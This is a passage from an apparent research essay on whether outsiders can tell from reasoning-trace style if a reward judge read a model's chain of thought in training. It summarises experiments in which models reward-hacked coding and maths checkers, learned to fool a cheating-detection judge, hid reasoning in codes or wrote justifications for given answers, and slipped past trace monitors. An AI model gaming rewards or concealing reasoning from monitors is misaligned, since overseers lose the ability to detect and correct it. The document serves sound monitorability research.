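Suppose the percentages in the example stay the same, but every polished model also keeps to one language because the same fine-tuning produced both habits. Then 60% of exposed models and 30% of unexposed ones show both signs. The combined ratio is 2 instead of 2.6, so the outsider's estimate should stay at 67%. The outsider can't tell this from the separate percentages, because each sign's own ratio is unchanged. Researchers would have to count how often the signs occur together.

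Models from one developer raise the same problem, because later models may learn their style from earlier ones. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that a company habitually lets reward judges read reasoning, then sees polished prose in three of its models in a row. If each observation independently doubles the odds, they rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the second and third models learned their style from the first, only the first observation counts, and the estimate should stay at 67%. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn objects to double-counting o3 and GPT-5. The objection applies equally to treating each new Claude as separate evidence of pressure.

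Some signs carry no information about training. For example, garbled text caused by a hosting company's faulty settings may look alarming, but it has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it is equally likely whether or not a reward judge read the model's reasoning in training.

### Why nobody knows the ratios

The public record gives only a very rough estimate. Four exposed models have raw reasoning whose prose can be compared: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos 5 and DeepSeek-R1. All but Mythos 5 are mostly readable. The comparison group is R1-Zero, Meta's Code World Model, o3 and the Claude 4.5 generation (counted as one model), and only the last is clearly readable. Readable reasoning is therefore three times as common in the exposed group, but the usual 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 18, so the true ratio could be below 1. If Meta's model counts as readable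 because Meta filtered out the gibberish, the estimate drops to 1.5. Even this wide interval assumes that the eight models are unrelated, though four of them are Claude models.

Exposure also varies in degree, from Anthropic's tiny first leak in Opus 4.6 to MiniMax's routine use of reward models that could read the reasoning. A single ratio for "exposed" models would average over these different cases. The share of episodes exposed is also an incomplete measure, because the reasoning may not affect a judge's rewards even when the judge can read it. Redwood Research suggested that OpenAI publish the average difference between rewards from judges that see the reasoning and judges that don't, divided by the standard deviation of rewards in training. Researchers could then compare how much pressure different leaks exerted, but only developers have the data.

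The developers who report exposure may also differ from those who don't. OpenAI found its leak by scanning old training runs, and a company that never runs such a scan has nothing to report. Some models with no reported exposure will therefore have been exposed. If 30% of them were, the share of supposedly unexposed models with polished prose in the illustrative example would rise from 30% to 39%, and the measured ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.5. Companies that look for leaks may also take more care over their fine-tuning examples, which would affect style and distort the ratio in a way that's hard to predict.

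### Shaped, read or concealing

An outsider who finds a suspicious reasoning trace might conclude that something in training shaped it, that a reward judge read the model's reasoning in training, or that the model now conceals things. Arguments about exposure often move from one of these conclusions to the next, although each needs different evidence.

Style is fairly good evidence that something shaped the trace, since neither side of the dispute about Claude expects an assistant's manner to appear by itself. But that something may just be the training examples. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on artificial grade-school maths problems, for which a program can check every step. Models trained on traces with unnecessary steps wrote unnecessary steps too. A trace that calculates only what the question requires may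 look like careful planning, but the model may just have copied the habit from its training examples.

Style is much weaker evidence that a judge read the reasoning, because fine-tuning, mechanical rules and inheritance can all produce the same style. A trait that matches a judge's known bias, like MiniMax-M1's padding, would point more specifically to a judge, but a company that knows its judge's biases also knows whether the judge read the reasoning, so it doesn't need this evidence.

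An outsider needs evidence of what a model did, as well as what it wrote, to show that it conceals things. A low admission rate is the most relevant sign, but spillover can also lower the rate, and some kinds of exposure raise it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes training in which one language model checks, in separate calls, whether an answer followed a planted influence and whether the trace openly cited that influence. The reward penalises a mismatch between the two, so the judge reads the reasoning to encourage disclosure. The likelihood ratio for a low admission rate could therefore be above or below 1, depending on what the judge rewarded.

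A trace can also be wrong without the model hiding anything. On the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues set, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had valid form and correct arithmetic, and their only error was using the wrong quantities. The models had learned from valid traces alone and had no incentive to conceal anything. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that rewarding right answers in reinforcement learning doesn't ensure that anyone can check the reasoning, or that the answer depends on it.

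An outsider can make a fairly confident guess about exposure and still learn little about concealment. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 20% of exposed models and 10% of unexposed ones conceal misbehaviour, and that style matters only as a clue to exposure. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the chance of concealment is 15%. If polished prose and the use of a single language raise the chance of exposure to 72%, the chance of concealment rises to 17%.

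### Training the same model with and without a judge

Researchers can measure a ratio directly by training a model twice on the same tasks and letting a judge read the reasoning in only one of the runs. Baker and colleagues used this design to study admissions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) also rated the text for legibility and coverage in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, so their experiment is more useful for judging style.

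The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks, each with a deliberate loophole. In the first, Python code had to pass only the two tests the model could see. In the second, the checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a maths problem. In the third, the model translated a mathematical statement into the formal language Lean, and the translation only had to compile, even if it was meaningless. In the exposed runs, a judge also read the prompt and the reasoning, and gave a higher reward when it found no sign of cheating. The researchers repeated each run three times.

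GPT-5.4 mini rated the reasoning of the finished models from 0 to 4:

| Task | Legibility, no judge | Legibility, with judge | Coverage, no judge | Coverage, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.81 | 1.67 |
| Maths | 3.97 | 3.95 | 2.13 | 3.27 |
| Lean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Legibility did not distinguish the runs, so its likelihood ratio here would be about 1. Coverage rose with exposure on two of the three tasks, but the exposed models' explanations were less reliable, and the judge became worse at recognising cheating on all three. On the Python task, the exposed model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the judge and went back to cheating.

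Silent cheating also wasn't a clear sign that a judge had read the reasoning. In maths and Lean, models trained without a judge also learned to write plausible reasoning and then submit a cheat. Exposure to a judge made this worse, but an outsider who saw one such trace could not have told which run it came from.

This experiment can't show that legibility is uninformative in general. The models wrote clearly from the start, so the ratings had almost no room to rise, and training lasted at most 2,000 steps. The judge's task was to detect cheating, which gave no reason to reward good prose. The unexposed runs had no judge, and a better comparison would give them the same judge but show it only the answer. Any effect on the reasoning from training answers to satisfy a judge would then occur in both groups. Researchers could then show the judge the reasoning in 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of episodes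 to find out how much exposure it takes to change the prose.

OpenAI could let outsiders compare styles for a commercial model by publishing randomly chosen traces from both its original training of GPT-5.4 Instant and the rerun.

Comparing checkpoints from a single run, as researchers did with o3, takes fewer resources but is less conclusive, because other parts of training also change the model between checkpoints. A developer could study exposure by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after a leak began, then doing the same over an equally long stretch without a leak.

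### Models with known faults

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained models to have specific faults in their reasoning and then tested whether simple measurements could detect them. This design can show whether a test for a fault works, but it can't estimate how common the fault is after exposure.

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on puzzles about binary strings, calendar dates and islands in a grid. One version learned to write its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and key terms. Another wrote about a different kind of puzzle and then gave the right answer to the original one. A third received the answer in its prompt and wrote reasoning to justify it. For comparison, they also trained a version on ordinary, correct reasoning.

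Each measurement changes the trace and checks how probable the model still finds its original answer:

- **Necessity** removes the trace. If the answer stays just as probable, the model didn't need the reasoning.
- **Paraphrasability** rewords the trace but keeps its meaning. If the answer becomes much less probable, the model may have been relying on a code in the wording.
- **Substantivity** replaces the trace with equally long reasoning about something else. If the answer stays just as probable, the content didn't matter.

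If the answer has probability *p* with the original trace and *q* without it, then

necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) ÷ −(log *p* + log *q*)

A fall from 90% to 18% scores 0.88, and no change scores 0. Substantivity uses the same formula, with *q* measured after the replacement. Paraphrasability reverses the sign, so a coded trace gets a negative score. The logarithms make the scores very sensitive when a model is nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, almost as high as the fall from 90% to 18%, though it would rarely change the answer. Outsiders should therefore be careful when comparing scores between models that differ in confidence.

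Each measurement detected the fault it was designed for. But the signal from the coded reasoning was strongest early in fine-tuning and later faded on the island puzzle, so someone who tested only the finished model might have missed it. The faults were also easy to detect because the test prompts gave the first model its codebook and still gave the third model the answer when the researchers removed its reasoning. A model that had picked up these faults by accident would not come with a codebook or a prompt containing the answer.

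A bad paraphrasability score would be evidence that a trace contains information people can't read, but not that a judge caused it, since these models all learned their faults by imitation. Liu and colleagues also point out that nobody can certify the original model's reasoning as healthy, and that removing or replacing a trace may confuse a model just because the situation is unfamiliar. Outsiders can make these measurements on open-weight models, where they can edit the trace and read the probabilities. For closed models, they depend on the developer to run the tests, as Anthropic did when it paraphrased Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems.

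### A blind test of the readers

The most direct test of what outsiders can infer would be to give readers unlabeled traces from exposed and unexposed models and ask them to sort the two. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest experiment is in Yan and Hewitt's *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), where the reader had to work out whether training had rewarded the stated task or something else, but no reward judge read the reasoning in either case.

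Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models from the same starting point, rewarding one model in each pair for misaligned behaviour and using the other as a control. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, and the misaligned model earned reward for exceeding it while the control earned reward for staying within it. In the second, the models compared two equally good responses, and the misaligned model earned reward for favouring the one from Gemini. In the third, the misaligned model earned reward for code that passed some tests but failed others. On average, the misaligned models showed the behaviour they were rewarded for in 87% of episodes, and the controls showed it in 5%.

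A second language model then read each trace, along with the prompt and a statement of the task's purpose. It flagged only 18% of the episodes in which a model had followed the wrong reward. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. On the comparison task, the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, so a stronger reader did no better than a weak one.

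The reader's average score for identifying the reward was 0.17 on Guan and colleagues' monitorability scale, worse than random guessing. Its flags could still be informative, because a cautious reader that misses most cases scores badly even if it raises few false alarms. Suppose the reader flagged 3% of the control models' traces. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise a 50% estimate to 86%. The absence of a flag would have a ratio of 0.85 and lower the same estimate only to 46%. An explicit statement in a trace can therefore be strong evidence, even when the lack of one is very weak evidence.

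The coding results also show why comparing one model of each kind isn't enough. Across runs that differed only in their random seed, the reasoning of the two gpt-oss models sometimes shrank to phrases such as "Output code" and sometimes stayed detailed enough for the reader to spot the faulty program. A reader who saw one terse model and one detailed model could easily have mistaken a chance difference for an effect of the reward.

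A test of whether readers can detect exposure would also have to prevent them from succeeding by recognising the model. In *Your thoughts tell who you are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare traces from two reasoning models, describe the differences in words and use them to classify new traces. Their project page, *Their thoughts tell who they are*, reports that even within the Qwen3 family, larger models read the problem more carefully, while smaller ones often went over the same information again. If most of the exposed models in a test were Claude, a sorter could do very well by learning to recognise Claude. A fair test would use a model family that the sorter has never seen.

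Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tests of what people can learn from reasoning traces. They use labels that others can reproduce, remove shortcuts such as length, and test each method on unfamiliar material. These precautions would also work in a blind test of exposure. On six of the nine tests, simpler methods, such as classifiers based on word frequencies or the network's internal activations, did better than GPT-5.2 reading the text. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to predict whether a model was about to stop reasoning. Given a few examples and asked for a yes or no, it answered yes every time, though the right answer was yes only half the time. A blind test of exposure should therefore include a word-frequency classifier as well as human readers and language models.

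The test would need many separate training runs, because a thousand traces from two models provide only two observations of exposure. Suppose researchers trained 20 exposed and 20 unexposed models and found polished prose in 12 of the exposed models and six of the unexposed ones. The ratio would be 2, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.3, so they couldn't rule out that polish was unrelated to exposure. With 100 models of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 1.4 to 2.8. That many runs would be practical only with small models, and researchers would still have to check whether the ratio holds for large ones.
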